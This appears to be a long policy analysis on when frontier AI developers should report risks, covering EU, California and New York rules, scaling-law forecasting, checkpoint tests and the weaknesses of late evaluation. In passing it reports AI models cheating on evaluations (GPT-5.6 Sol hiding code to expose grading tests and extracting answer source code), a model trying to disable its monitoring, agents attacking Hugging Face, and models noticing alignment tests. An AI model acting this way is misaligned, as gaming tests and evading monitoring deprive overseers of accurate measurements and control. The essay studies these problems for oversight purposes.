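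Under Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, if a model reached an evaluation threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would either put further deployment or development on hold or add protocols such as more precise evaluations. Because the company could add protocols instead of pausing, this was not a firm promise to stop.

The case for repeated assessment depends on what the company does with the results, as well as how often it tests. If a finding can't delay anything, frequent tests give the company more information but no more control. But if every worrying result stops a billion-dollar project, managers have a reason to choose easy tests. A rule that delays only the next risky step, such as internet access or wider internal use, gives them less reason to do so.

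### California and New York

California already has both a release deadline and a regular reporting schedule. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model before making it available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53*. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the office to provide a confidential way to submit them.

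Suppose staff start using the model from the earlier worked example on day 130, soon after pre-training ends, and the company's summaries are due on days 90 and 180. If the company has assessed the risks of this use, the Californian office receives a summary on day 180, which is 50 days after first use and 30 days before release. The EU's AI Office might receive its first routine account of the model's risks on day 210, when the company releases the model. If the company never releases the model, California still receives summaries, but the EU may never receive a Model Report.

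This is an advantage over the final EU Code, but it has limits. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that hasn't assessed a model's internal use may have nothing to send. The summaries cover internal use, so they may leave out a model still in training. The company can also propose another reasonable schedule, and less frequent summaries would reduce the advantage over a report at release.

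New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the core transparency requirements remain largely intact and both states now define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for a company that spends a billion dollars on a model, so compliance will depend more on companies' concern for their reputations.

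The Act also applies earlier than a law triggered by a model's release. Under the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the developer has to renew the statement only every two years, or sooner if the model changes ownership or the filed information materially changes. Two years is long enough for six consecutive 120-day pre-training runs, so the statement is a poor way to track what frontier models can do, though it may help officials find out who is building them in New York.

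### Which model, and how late

Regular reports often cover several models, which has advantages and drawbacks. Many of the risks depend on the company rather than on any one model. If five models run on the same network with the same monitoring, one account of the network's security is more useful than five copies. The incidents of 2026 came mostly from failures in the environment around the models, which a company-wide report is well suited to describe.

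However, readers may not be able to tell which model a finding concerns. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify the grouping. Under California's law, companies report on internal use of their "frontier models", in the plural. Suppose a company reports in a summary that "a research model" tried to disable its monitoring. An official needs to know whether the company has retired that model, is about to release it, or is using it to train the next one. Developers could solve most of this problem by naming the model version and the test date beside each finding. They should already have this information if they keep records like those in METR's template.

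The delay between reports is harder to fix. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 January that covers its models as of 1 January, and publishes the next report on 31 July. If staff start using a new model on 2 January, the public could wait almost seven months for a regular report that covers it. Anthropic's rule on extra analyses should usually prevent such a long wait for a much riskier model. But the rule's 30 days start when the company determines that the model is riskier, not when staff first use it. If staff take ten weeks to reach that conclusion, readers may wait more than three months.

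Anthropic partly anticipates this. In each Risk Report, it reviews whether earlier decisions to deploy riskier models internally still look reasonable, if those decisions would otherwise have fallen between reports. The review might make managers more careful, but it comes too late to change those decisions.

Even quarterly reports can miss a fast sequence of events. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in late May 2026 and finished their attack on Hugging Face about seven weeks later, on 13 July, so both events could have fallen between two reports. Monthly reports might have helped, but they would have added work for both officials and developers. If 5 to 15 companies each reported every three months, the AI Office would receive 20 to 60 reports a year, compared with the 15 to 45 early reports estimated above. If they reported monthly, it would receive 60 to 180.

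A developer could instead keep the quarterly report and send a one-page notice before certain steps, such as connecting a new model to the internet, giving it to many more employees, or letting it run important internal systems. The notice would identify the model, give its latest test results and list any safeguards that weren't ready. Officials could ask questions before a mistake led to an incident, but they wouldn't have to approve the step, so the notice needn't delay it. Notices would work best for steps the developer plans. If a model gained access on its own, the developer would still need monitoring that can stop the model within minutes, and would have to report the breach soon afterwards.

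## What can be known about a model before its training ends

An early report or notice is only as good as the information the developer has when writing it. Microsoft claims in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that a developer knows too little while training is under way. Supporters of early reports reply that developers already make forecasts before their largest training runs. Both are partly right, because developers can predict some properties of an unfinished model very accurately, but most of these are not the properties that make a model dangerous.

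### Predicting the loss

A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions of text are during pre-training, so a lower loss is better. If developers tune their models well, the final loss falls along a smooth curve as they spend more computing power on training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this formula for the curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with that much compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss, aC^b, shrinks as compute grows because b is negative. Its size depends on a, and how fast it shrinks depends on b.

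To predict the loss of a large model, a developer trains several small ones, finds the values of a, b and c that best match their losses, and puts the large model's compute into the formula. In an invented example, three small models use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and finish with losses of 2.50, 2.29 and 2.13. These losses fit the formula with a = 1, b = −0.1 and c = 1.5, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above 1.5. For a large model using 100,000 units, the developer would predict a loss of 1.82.

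Small errors grow over such a distance. If engineers had tuned the third trial run slightly badly, raising its loss by 0.01, the prediction would have been 1.88, an error six times as large. The same mistake in the second run would have made the prediction about 0.10 too low. Developers can reduce this problem by using many more than three runs.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's loss without using any results from the run itself. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction, for loss on internal code kept out of the training data, was very accurate.

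The curve assumes that the developer divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, start from a formula that treats the two separately. In more common letters, it is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model), D is the amount of training data, and E is the irreducible loss. A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from trial runs. Compute (C) is proportional to N × D, so if a developer with a fixed compute budget doubles the size of its model, it has to halve the data. At the best split, shifting a little compute between size and data doesn't lower the loss. If the developer keeps to the best split as its budget grows, the loss above E falls in proportion to C^b, as in OpenAI's formula, with b = −αβ/(α+β). If α and β are both 0.3,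 for example, b is −0.15, and ten times as much compute cuts the loss above E by about 29%.

Even experts have drawn wrong conclusions about large models from experiments on small ones. In 2020, the influential paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data as they used more computing power, and several companies then trained large models on too little data. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each team had counted parameters and tuned its small models.

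Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. Whether this worked depended mainly on how many combinations of training settings they had tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they saw no curve, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the curve was visible but predicted the loss of larger models poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate curve.

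Small models need many tries because they are unusually sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four random combinations therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

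These models are tiny by frontier standards, and Lourie and colleagues warn against relying on exact extrapolations. They are more confident in comparisons. Their small runs showed which of two ways of arranging a model's layers would work better as models grew, a question that had taken the field years to settle. A developer might be confident that its new design will outperform the old one at a given size, but much less sure by how much.

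The developer has much of this evidence before the main run begins. Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments, rather than the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model. An official who receives a loss forecast could ask how many trial runs it is based on, how large they were and how thoroughly the developer tuned them, and the developer could answer these questions on the first day of training.

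### Why a good loss forecast can miss a dangerous ability

A model's loss is an average over a huge amount of text, very little of which concerns building weapons or breaking into computers. Suppose a skill affects a thousandth of the text, and the model suddenly halves its loss there. If its loss on that text was average before, its overall loss falls by only 0.05%, too little to notice on a chart.

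Dangerous tasks also tend to have many steps. If the steps succeed independently, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step completes a ten-step task 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a model with a 95% chance completes it 60% of the time (0.95^10).

| Success rate per step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
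| 99% | 90% | 61% |

If a forecaster predicts that a model will have a 90% chance of success at each step of a ten-step task, and the prediction could be wrong by five percentage points either way, the forecast for each step is quite good. But the model's chance of completing the whole task could be anywhere between 20% and 60%. If the developer has set its danger threshold at a 50% chance of completing the task, the model crosses it at about 93% per step. That is within the forecast's margin of error, so managers can't tell from the forecast whether the model will cross the threshold.

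The steps of a real task are rarely independent. An agent that notices its mistakes can retry a failed step, which makes long tasks easier than they appear in the table. But if it misunderstands the task at the start, it may fail every later step, however good it is at each one. Developers therefore have to test whole tasks as well as single steps, but a half-trained model may be unable to attempt a whole task.

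#### The effect of answer format

The way a test is scored can hide steady progress. On many multiple-choice tests, evaluators count a question as correct if the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other option. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 10% and the most tempting wrong answer 5%, with the rest spread over words that aren't options. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the small one did, but gets the question wrong.

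In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute, for five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they scored only the probability the model gave the right answer. This share fell to 40% when they compared the right answer with the wrong options, and fell again when they marked each answer right or wrong.

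Forecasting the final score also requires predicting how much probability the model will assign to the wrong answers, which vary from question to question. A developer can avoid some of this problem by forecasting the probability of the right answer instead of the percentage correct. It can also forecast an average across many tests, which earlier research cited by Schaeffer and colleagues found easier to predict than performance on single tasks. But an average over dozens of tests is weak evidence of whether a model can help make a pathogen.

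### How well forecasts of test scores have done

Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded these forecasts before training finished, using only information it had before training started. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI published as a chart, was very accurate. Most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

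This was an impressive result, but it covered problems that smaller models could already solve. To fit the curve, OpenAI needed every model to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, because a success rate close to zero is very hard to estimate. A developer therefore can't use the method to predict an ability that none of its smaller models has, which is the kind a safety forecast most needs to cover.

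OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it.

#### Forty-six tasks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) used an earlier study's results on 46 tasks to check how often scores change predictably as pre-training loss falls. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, the score followed a simple curve that researchers can extend to larger models.

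The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, scores got worse as the loss improved. On others, scores rose and fell at different points, were too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend. In the fifth group, which Lourie and colleagues call "breakthrough" scaling, scores stayed flat and then rose sharply. This pattern is the most worrying for safety because small models' scores show no sign of the later rise.

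Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Scores on one of them, the everyday-knowledge test CommonsenseQA, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in model design and in details such as the number of answer choices. A developer that changes how it runs a test between two generations of models may therefore break the trend it was relying on.

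The 61% figure comes from 46 ordinary academic tests, so it can't be taken as the share of dangerous abilities that are unpredictable. The researchers also relied on existing data from two projects that may share biases, and they think better techniques could make forecasts more reliable. Still, their results are a good reason to reject a forecast of a dangerous ability if the developer can show only a good forecast of loss. The developer should have to show that the trend holds for that ability or a very similar one.

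In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. This helps a developer compare two designs, but it is of limited use for forecasting safety. Frontier developers often change their data between generations, and the finding doesn't show what abilities a model will have at a loss no model has reached before.

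#### How close the smaller model has to be

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied tests in which a model has to write out a solution. This is closer to how people use models than multiple choice. They used Pythia, a family of eight small public models with saved checkpoints, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. For each checkpoint, they measured the pass rate, meaning the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They then fitted this formula:

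−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^α

This formula has the same shape as the one for loss, but E, A and α depend on the number of attempts. The researchers then tried to predict the largest model's score using only checkpoints trained with less compute. On grade-school mathematics with 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable if the best checkpoint had at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it needed about a thirtieth. Forecasts from smaller checkpoints were much worse.

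For 1 or 100 attempts, the error settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. An error of that size would put the forecast between 47% and 54% if the true pass rate were 50%, and between 1.4% and 3% if it were 2%. That would be accurate enough for most decisions about safeguards.

The probability that a model assigns to a correct solution written by someone else was a more stable measure. Its relationship to the pass rate barely changed across models whose compute differed by a factor of 100,000. It takes little compute to calculate because the model doesn't have to generate anything. A developer would still have to forecast this probability for its new model or measure it on a checkpoint, and the resulting predictions of the pass rate were no more accurate overall.

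If the hundredfold limit also applied to frontier models, it would favour a report during training over one at the planning stage. In the earlier 120-day example, the main run passes 1% of its planned compute on the second day. By day 42, when the early report would have been due, it has reached 35%, so the developer must extrapolate by a factor of less than three. Before training starts, the developer must rely on separate trial runs, which may be thousands of times smaller than the main run.

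Applying the limit this way has two problems. First, the limit may not hold at the EU's threshold, which is about 460 times the compute used to train the largest Pythia model. Second, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, as a run nears its end. This lowers the loss, so a mid-run checkpoint looks worse than a finished model that used the same compute. In the 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues, reducing the learning rate in the trial runs cut the squared error of the loss forecast by 98%. A developer could likewise train a copy of its day-42 checkpoint at a decreasing learning rate before testing it.

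Even a well-fitted curve can give a wrong forecast if the developer changes how models are trained or tested. With few attempts per problem, the Pythia curve levels off at a pass rate of about 14%, however much compute goes into training. OpenAI had already reported 92% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark, though it had included part of the benchmark's training set in the model's data and asked the model to reason step by step. The Pythia curve described one family of models, trained on one dataset and tested in one way. The accuracy of a forecast for a new frontier model depends on how much the developer has changed these conditions.

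### Forecasting agents and reinforcement learning

Agents are harder to forecast than models that answer exam questions, because their tasks have more steps and depend on tools. METR suggests several forecasting methods in its template. A developer can run controlled experiments that vary model size, training compute and compute per answer. It can also compare successive generations of its own models, follow trends across the field, and ask experts for estimates. The developer then states the probability that it will develop a model above its danger threshold within a given number of months, and gives an early, a middle and a late date.

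METR leaves these numbers blank for the company to fill in, but its reading list includes its own research on how long a task AI agents can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and track how that length changes from one model to the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it is one hour today. If it doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours in a year, but if it doubles every seven months, it will reach only a little over three. An agent that can complete eight-hour tasks needs very different safeguards from one that can manage only three-hour tasks, and both forecasts could be reasonable readings of the same data.

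A trend in the capabilities of the best models over time is better at predicting when somebody will build a capable agent than whether a particular model will be one. An official could use it to decide when to prepare, but would need the developer's own evidence to decide what to ask about the model now in training.

A pre-training loss curve is harder to interpret when a model will later go through reinforcement learning, because the curve doesn't cover that training. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But that training taught the model to give answers that people preferred, whereas developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to complete long tasks. More of their progress also comes from work after pre-training. The GPT-4 result is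 therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier model will gain from later training today.

Evaluators looking for early signs of what later training might add should give a checkpoint many attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it can do little with a problem the model never solves. A checkpoint that solves a problem once in 500 attempts gives training a success to reward, but a test with one attempt per problem would almost certainly record a failure. Even 100 failures in a row are weak evidence of inability, since a model with a 3% success rate would produce that result about 5% of the time.

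The Pythia results support testing with many attempts. With about 100 or more attempts, the ceiling in the fitted curve disappeared, and pass rates improved faster with compute. Such tests can reveal progress that a single attempt would miss. But they don't show how far reinforcement learning will raise the success rate, because that also depends on the training tasks, the quality of the scoring and how long the developer continues the training. Six weeks into pre-training, a developer may not have settled any of these.

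A model's behaviour is harder to predict than its ability. The rise in probing before OpenAI's July 2026 incident happened during reinforcement learning, so a developer still in pre-training can only plan to watch for such trends.

### What tests on a checkpoint can show

A checkpoint's success on a dangerous task is stronger evidence about the finished model than its failure. If a half-trained model completes the task, the finished one probably can too, unless the developer deliberately removes the ability. A checkpoint that fails may have done so only because it could not yet follow the instruction, so an official should treat the ability it shows as a minimum.

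Evaluators can raise that minimum with more effort. Beyond quick post-training and prompting, METR's template suggests letting the model write out its reasoning, combining several models, connecting the model to tools, and letting evaluators examine its internal workings. It recommends more effort when a model is closer to a danger threshold and when the people who might misuse it are more skilled. A developer that expects state-backed hackers to use its model in attacks should test it with methods close to theirs.

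Quick tests also have statistical limits. If a checkpoint answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, chance could easily move the score by four points either way, so a rise to 25% at the next checkpoint might not reflect a real improvement. Developers can use more questions or wait for a trend over several checkpoints, but waiting is risky if the ability is growing quickly. METR would allow developers to run less rigorous tests for exploration if they label the tests as preliminary and don't base a decision on them alone.

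SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, argued in comments on an early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that an ability can appear quickly. It cited research in which models' skill at learning from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If a dangerous ability did the same, tests at every doubling of compute would catch it at least twice while it was emerging, but tests at every quadrupling might catch it only once. The research concerned a general skill, so it doesn't show that a dangerous one would appear as quickly. But in the 120-day run, compute grows almost threefold after day 42, which would be enough for much of such a change.

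#### Acting on a bad result

SaferAI describes a tempting but poor response to a worrying test result, in which the developer returns to the last checkpoint, changes the mix of training data and continues training until the model passes. The new training method may get the model past the test while leaving most of the danger in place. In the worst case, the developer would select a model that performs worse in tests than in real use.

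SaferAI also points to evidence that late changes to training often leave a model's underlying abilities intact. It would prefer developers to use "risk scaling laws" to predict dangerous abilities from small models, and to take precautions from the start of the main run. It admits this needs more research. The results on the 46 ordinary tasks suggest that such predictions will be difficult, since researchers would have to find smooth trends for abilities that are rarer and harder to measure.

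Developers could keep the test that informs training separate from the one that decides whether the model may proceed. If engineers never see the questions in the second test, they can't keep adjusting the training data until the model passes. A developer could also respond to a bad result by increasing security or restricting access, which would reduce the risk even if an attempt to remove a dangerous ability fails.

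### How much can change after pre-training

A model can achieve more without further training if it gets many attempts. Suppose it finds a working way into a computer system in 2% of independent attempts. With 100 attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can often check automatically whether a break-in worked, so failed attempts waste little time. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to check each attempt, so repetition helps much less. Early forecasts of cyber risk should therefore allow more for repeated attempts than forecasts of biological risk.

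Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much the number of attempts matters. On grade-school mathematics, the fitted value of α was 0.121 with few attempts, so ten times as much training compute would remove about 24% of the part of the negative logarithm that compute can reduce. With many attempts, α was 0.375, and the same increase would remove about 58%. The models and their training were the same in both cases, so a developer that tests only single attempts could underestimate how quickly its models are becoming dangerous to release.

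Finishing a model can also make it safer. When OpenAI tested its research model with ChatGPT's instructions and software, attacks fell a hundredfold. No forecast of the model's ability would have included this drop, because the ability hadn't changed. OpenAI could measure the drop only once both the model and the software existed.

SaferAI expects that within a year of a model's release, people will have better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods than any the evaluators tried. It gives no measurements, and how much these methods improve performance probably varies a lot between tasks. The expected improvement is still a good reason to describe any test result as what the model could do with the methods available at the time.

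Developers can allow for forecasting errors with a wider safety margin, which METR would base partly on the company's record of inaccurate forecasts. Building that record requires a developer to write down its predictions before it sees the results. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's HumanEval scores, and said in its 2023 report that it hoped registering forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. If a company's last four forecasts of cyber scores were all ten points too low, its managers and regulators would know to expect the next model to score higher than forecast. An early report would have been a convenient place to register these predictions.

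### Facts, forecasts and findings

Much of what the third draft asked for concerns compute, data, security and plans, which a developer can describe accurately at any time without predicting the model's abilities. The developer can also test its security before training ends by asking specialists to try to steal the weights of an existing model from the same network.

Forecasts of different results improve at different rates during pre-training. By day 42, a developer should have a very good estimate of the final loss and perhaps a useful one for some mathematics and coding scores. But it may know little more than it did at the start about what the model will do as an agent, because that depends heavily on reinforcement learning and tools. A report that gave a single confidence level for all these forecasts would mislead readers in the way Microsoft feared.

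Developers can assess refusals, safeguards and behaviour only once the model is close to finished. Even a finished model may not be enough for some risks. Microsoft's paper *Key Considerations* argues that harmful manipulation is especially hard to measure in a model by itself, because it usually depends on features that companies add when they build the model into a product. Developers may therefore not have good evidence about a risk like this until some time after training ends.

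The table applies these distinctions to the six contents of the proposed early report, as METR paraphrases them.

| Content | At planning | Mid-way through pre-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques and assets used | Facts about the plan: intended size, data, compute and methods | Facts about the data and compute used so far | A complete record, including reinforcement learning and tools |
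| Risks identified | A list based on earlier models and outside research | The same list, with any surprises from checkpoint tests | A list revised after expert testing; some risks from later products still missing |
| Forecasts of capabilities and risk levels | A good forecast of loss, rough ones of some test scores, and wide ranges for dangerous abilities | Better forecasts of loss and some scores; gains from reinforcement learning still very uncertain | Measurements in place of most forecasts; new forecasts for later updates and tools |
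| Existing risk analysis | Findings from earlier models and small trial runs | Minimum estimates of ability from checkpoints | Findings on abilities, behaviour and safeguards |
| Planned analysis and safeguards | Facts about the plan: tests, staff and safeguards to build | A revised plan, with progress so far | Plans for monitoring, repeat tests and later versions |
| Risks during development | Facts about current security and planned access; forecasts of what could go wrong | Facts about security, access, monitoring and any incidents so far | A record of what went wrong, and the continuing risks of theft and internal use |

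## How early warning trades off against later accuracy

Even a poor forecast of a model's dangerous abilities may be worth having if it leads the developer to prevent enough harm. How accurate it has to be depends on how serious its mistakes would be and on what the developer would have done without it.

### What an early forecast is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a fifth of new frontier models are dangerous, meaning that they will cause harm during development unless the developer takes special precautions, such as isolating its test network and monitoring every run. Without the precautions, each dangerous model causes 40 units of harm. The precautions cost 5 units and prevent all of it. An early report costs 0.5 units, and the developer takes the precautions only if the report's forecast flags the model as dangerous. The forecast flags 70% of dangerous models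 and 20% of safe ones.

With no report and no precautions, the expected cost is 0.2 × 40 = 8 units per model. With a report, the cost has three parts:

- The forecast flags 14% of all models correctly (0.2 × 0.7) and 16% wrongly (0.8 × 0.2). Precautions for these 30% cost 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units.
- The forecast misses the remaining dangerous models, which are 6% of the total (0.2 × 0.3). They cause 0.06 × 40 = 2.4 units of harm.
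- The report itself costs 0.5 units.

The total is 4.4 units, which is 3.6 less than doing nothing. But the developer could also skip the forecast and take precautions for every model, for a total of 5 units. That is only 0.6 more than the total with the report, so with a slightly worse forecast, taking precautions for every model would be the better option.

| Dangerous models the forecast catches | Cost with an early report | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of precautions for every model |
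|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.7 | 8 | 5 |
| 70% | 4.4 | 8 | 5 |
| 60% | 5.1 | 8 | 5 |
| 20% | 7.9 | 8 | 5 |

In the last row, the forecast flags safe and dangerous models equally often, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The report still does slightly better than inaction, because precautions are worth taking even for a model picked at random. Beating inaction is therefore too weak a test of an early report. The report also has to beat standing precautions, which in this example requires a forecast that catches at least 61% of dangerous models.

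The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. With the original 70% forecast, the report is the best option if between about 6% and 24% of models are dangerous. Below that range the developer should do nothing, and above it the developer should protect every model. People who think most new frontier models are dangerous during development should therefore care less about forecasts than people who think a few are.

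Cheaper precautions also weaken the case for a report. If they cost less than about 4.1 units, the developer should take them every time. It should also do so if more than about a tenth of the harm would happen before anyone acts on the report, because standing precautions work from the first day.

Less effective precautions have the opposite effect. If they prevent only half the harm, using them for every model leads to a loss of 9 units, which is worse than doing nothing, while relying on the report leads to a loss of 7.2. It then makes sense to save the precautions for the models most likely to need them.

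A developer can also combine the two approaches. Suppose that basic precautions cost 1.5 units and prevent half the harm, and that further precautions cost 3.5 units and prevent the rest. If the developer takes the basic precautions for every model and adds the further ones only when the forecast flags a model, the total is 4.25 units, slightly less than with the report alone. This works only because the basic precautions prevent half the harm for 30% of the full cost. If they cost 2.5 units, half the full cost, the combination would cost 4.95 units.

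These are losses to everyone, and a company may bear only some of them. If it bears a tenth of the harm, it expects to lose 0.8 units by doing nothing, about 2.2 with the report and 5 with universal precautions, so a purely selfish company would do nothing. This is a reason to require something of developers, but it doesn't show whether regulators should require a forecast or the precautions.

### When an early all-clear weakens the late test

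An early report may affect how well evaluators test the finished model because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate when better evidence arrives. An evaluator who has read that a model is probably harmless may give up after a few failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability, and a manager may schedule a shorter test after reading the same report.

Safety engineers call a similar problem "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what people already believe. An early report could become the first draft of such a safety case if nobody later has a reason to challenge it.

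Suppose that missing a dangerous model in the late test costs 90 units more than catching it, because customers then get access. Anchoring on an all-clear can affect only the dangerous models that the forecast missed, which are 6% of the total. If the late test's catch rate on those models falls by d, the extra cost is:

0.06 × 90 × d = 5.4d

The early report gains 3.6 units over doing nothing. To cancel that gain, d would have to be 3.6 / 5.4, or about 67 percentage points, which means that a test that would have caught 80% of these models would catch only 13%. Anchoring is unlikely to have that large an effect. But the report gains only 0.6 units over standing precautions, and a fall of 11 points would cancel that. Cutting a few days from an evaluation team's schedule could plausibly reduce the share of these models it catches by 11 points.

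An early warning can also improve the late test, if evaluators work harder on a model that the forecast flagged. Flagged dangerous models are 14% of the total, so raising the catch rate on them by 10 points saves 1.26 units. This would make up for a fall of 23 points on the models that the forecast cleared. However, there may not be enough evaluators to do extra work on one model without doing less on another. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite having raised money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

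The 67-point figure depends on early and late errors being independent, so that a dangerous model the forecast missed is no harder to catch later than any other. The errors are probably not independent, because the same company may use similar questions in both assessments, and an ability that nobody thought of in March may still be overlooked in September.

Suppose instead that the late test catches 80% of dangerous models overall but only 50% of those that the forecast missed. The early report doesn't cause this lower rate, since the test would have missed the same models without it. Anchoring can now lower the catch rate on these models by at most 50 percentage points. The resulting loss of 2.7 units is enough to cancel the advantage over standing precautions, but not the whole gain over doing nothing.

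The bigger problem with related errors is false confidence. If the errors are independent and the late test never flags a safe model, a model that passes both assessments has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous. With related errors, the chance is 4.5%. An official who treats the second pass as fully independent of the first would underestimate the risk by more than half.

A developer could measure anchoring in its teams by giving the early report to only half of its evaluators and comparing what the two groups find. It would need to use models whose dangerous abilities it already knows, because otherwise it couldn't tell which group was right.

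### How accurate late assessment is

According to Microsoft's paper, evaluations after post-training are likely to give a "much clearer and more useful look" at a model's risks. But a late assessment has to be finished in time, and recent ones have had trouble with short schedules, cheating and models that recognise tests.

#### Time to test

The Future of Life Institute asked companies about outside testing of models they released in 2025. The companies reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was no more than three weeks for GPT-5, between three and five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4.

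Late testing can also come after the decision it should inform. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff, so its assessment of the risks of internal use was late. xAI reported that its outside tests finished before wide internal deployment.

Outsiders used to wait even longer for results. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's report on GPT-4o to 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the model's release. The report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet came more than four months after release. METR has since become much faster, and published its reports on o3, GPT-5 and, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 on the day each model was released. A report on release day is still too late for the public to question the release, though METR may have told the company its findings earlier.

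#### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

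METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

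The choice of method could greatly change a company's view of the model. The first estimate put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The third implied that Sol could do tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but an early forecast would also have used a trend and the developer's own figures. Waiting for the finished model therefore added less in this case than Microsoft's argument suggests.

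OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026). It treated Sol and two smaller models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none reached that level in AI self-improvement. The same week, Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face during tests with reduced safeguards. The card's assessment of the product may still have been right, but it did not warn readers about what was happening with a version of the model inside the company.

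#### Models that recognise tests

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The fall is encouraging if Sol was less suspicious of the tests but worrying if it noticed just as often and didn't write it down, and the percentages alone don't show which happened.

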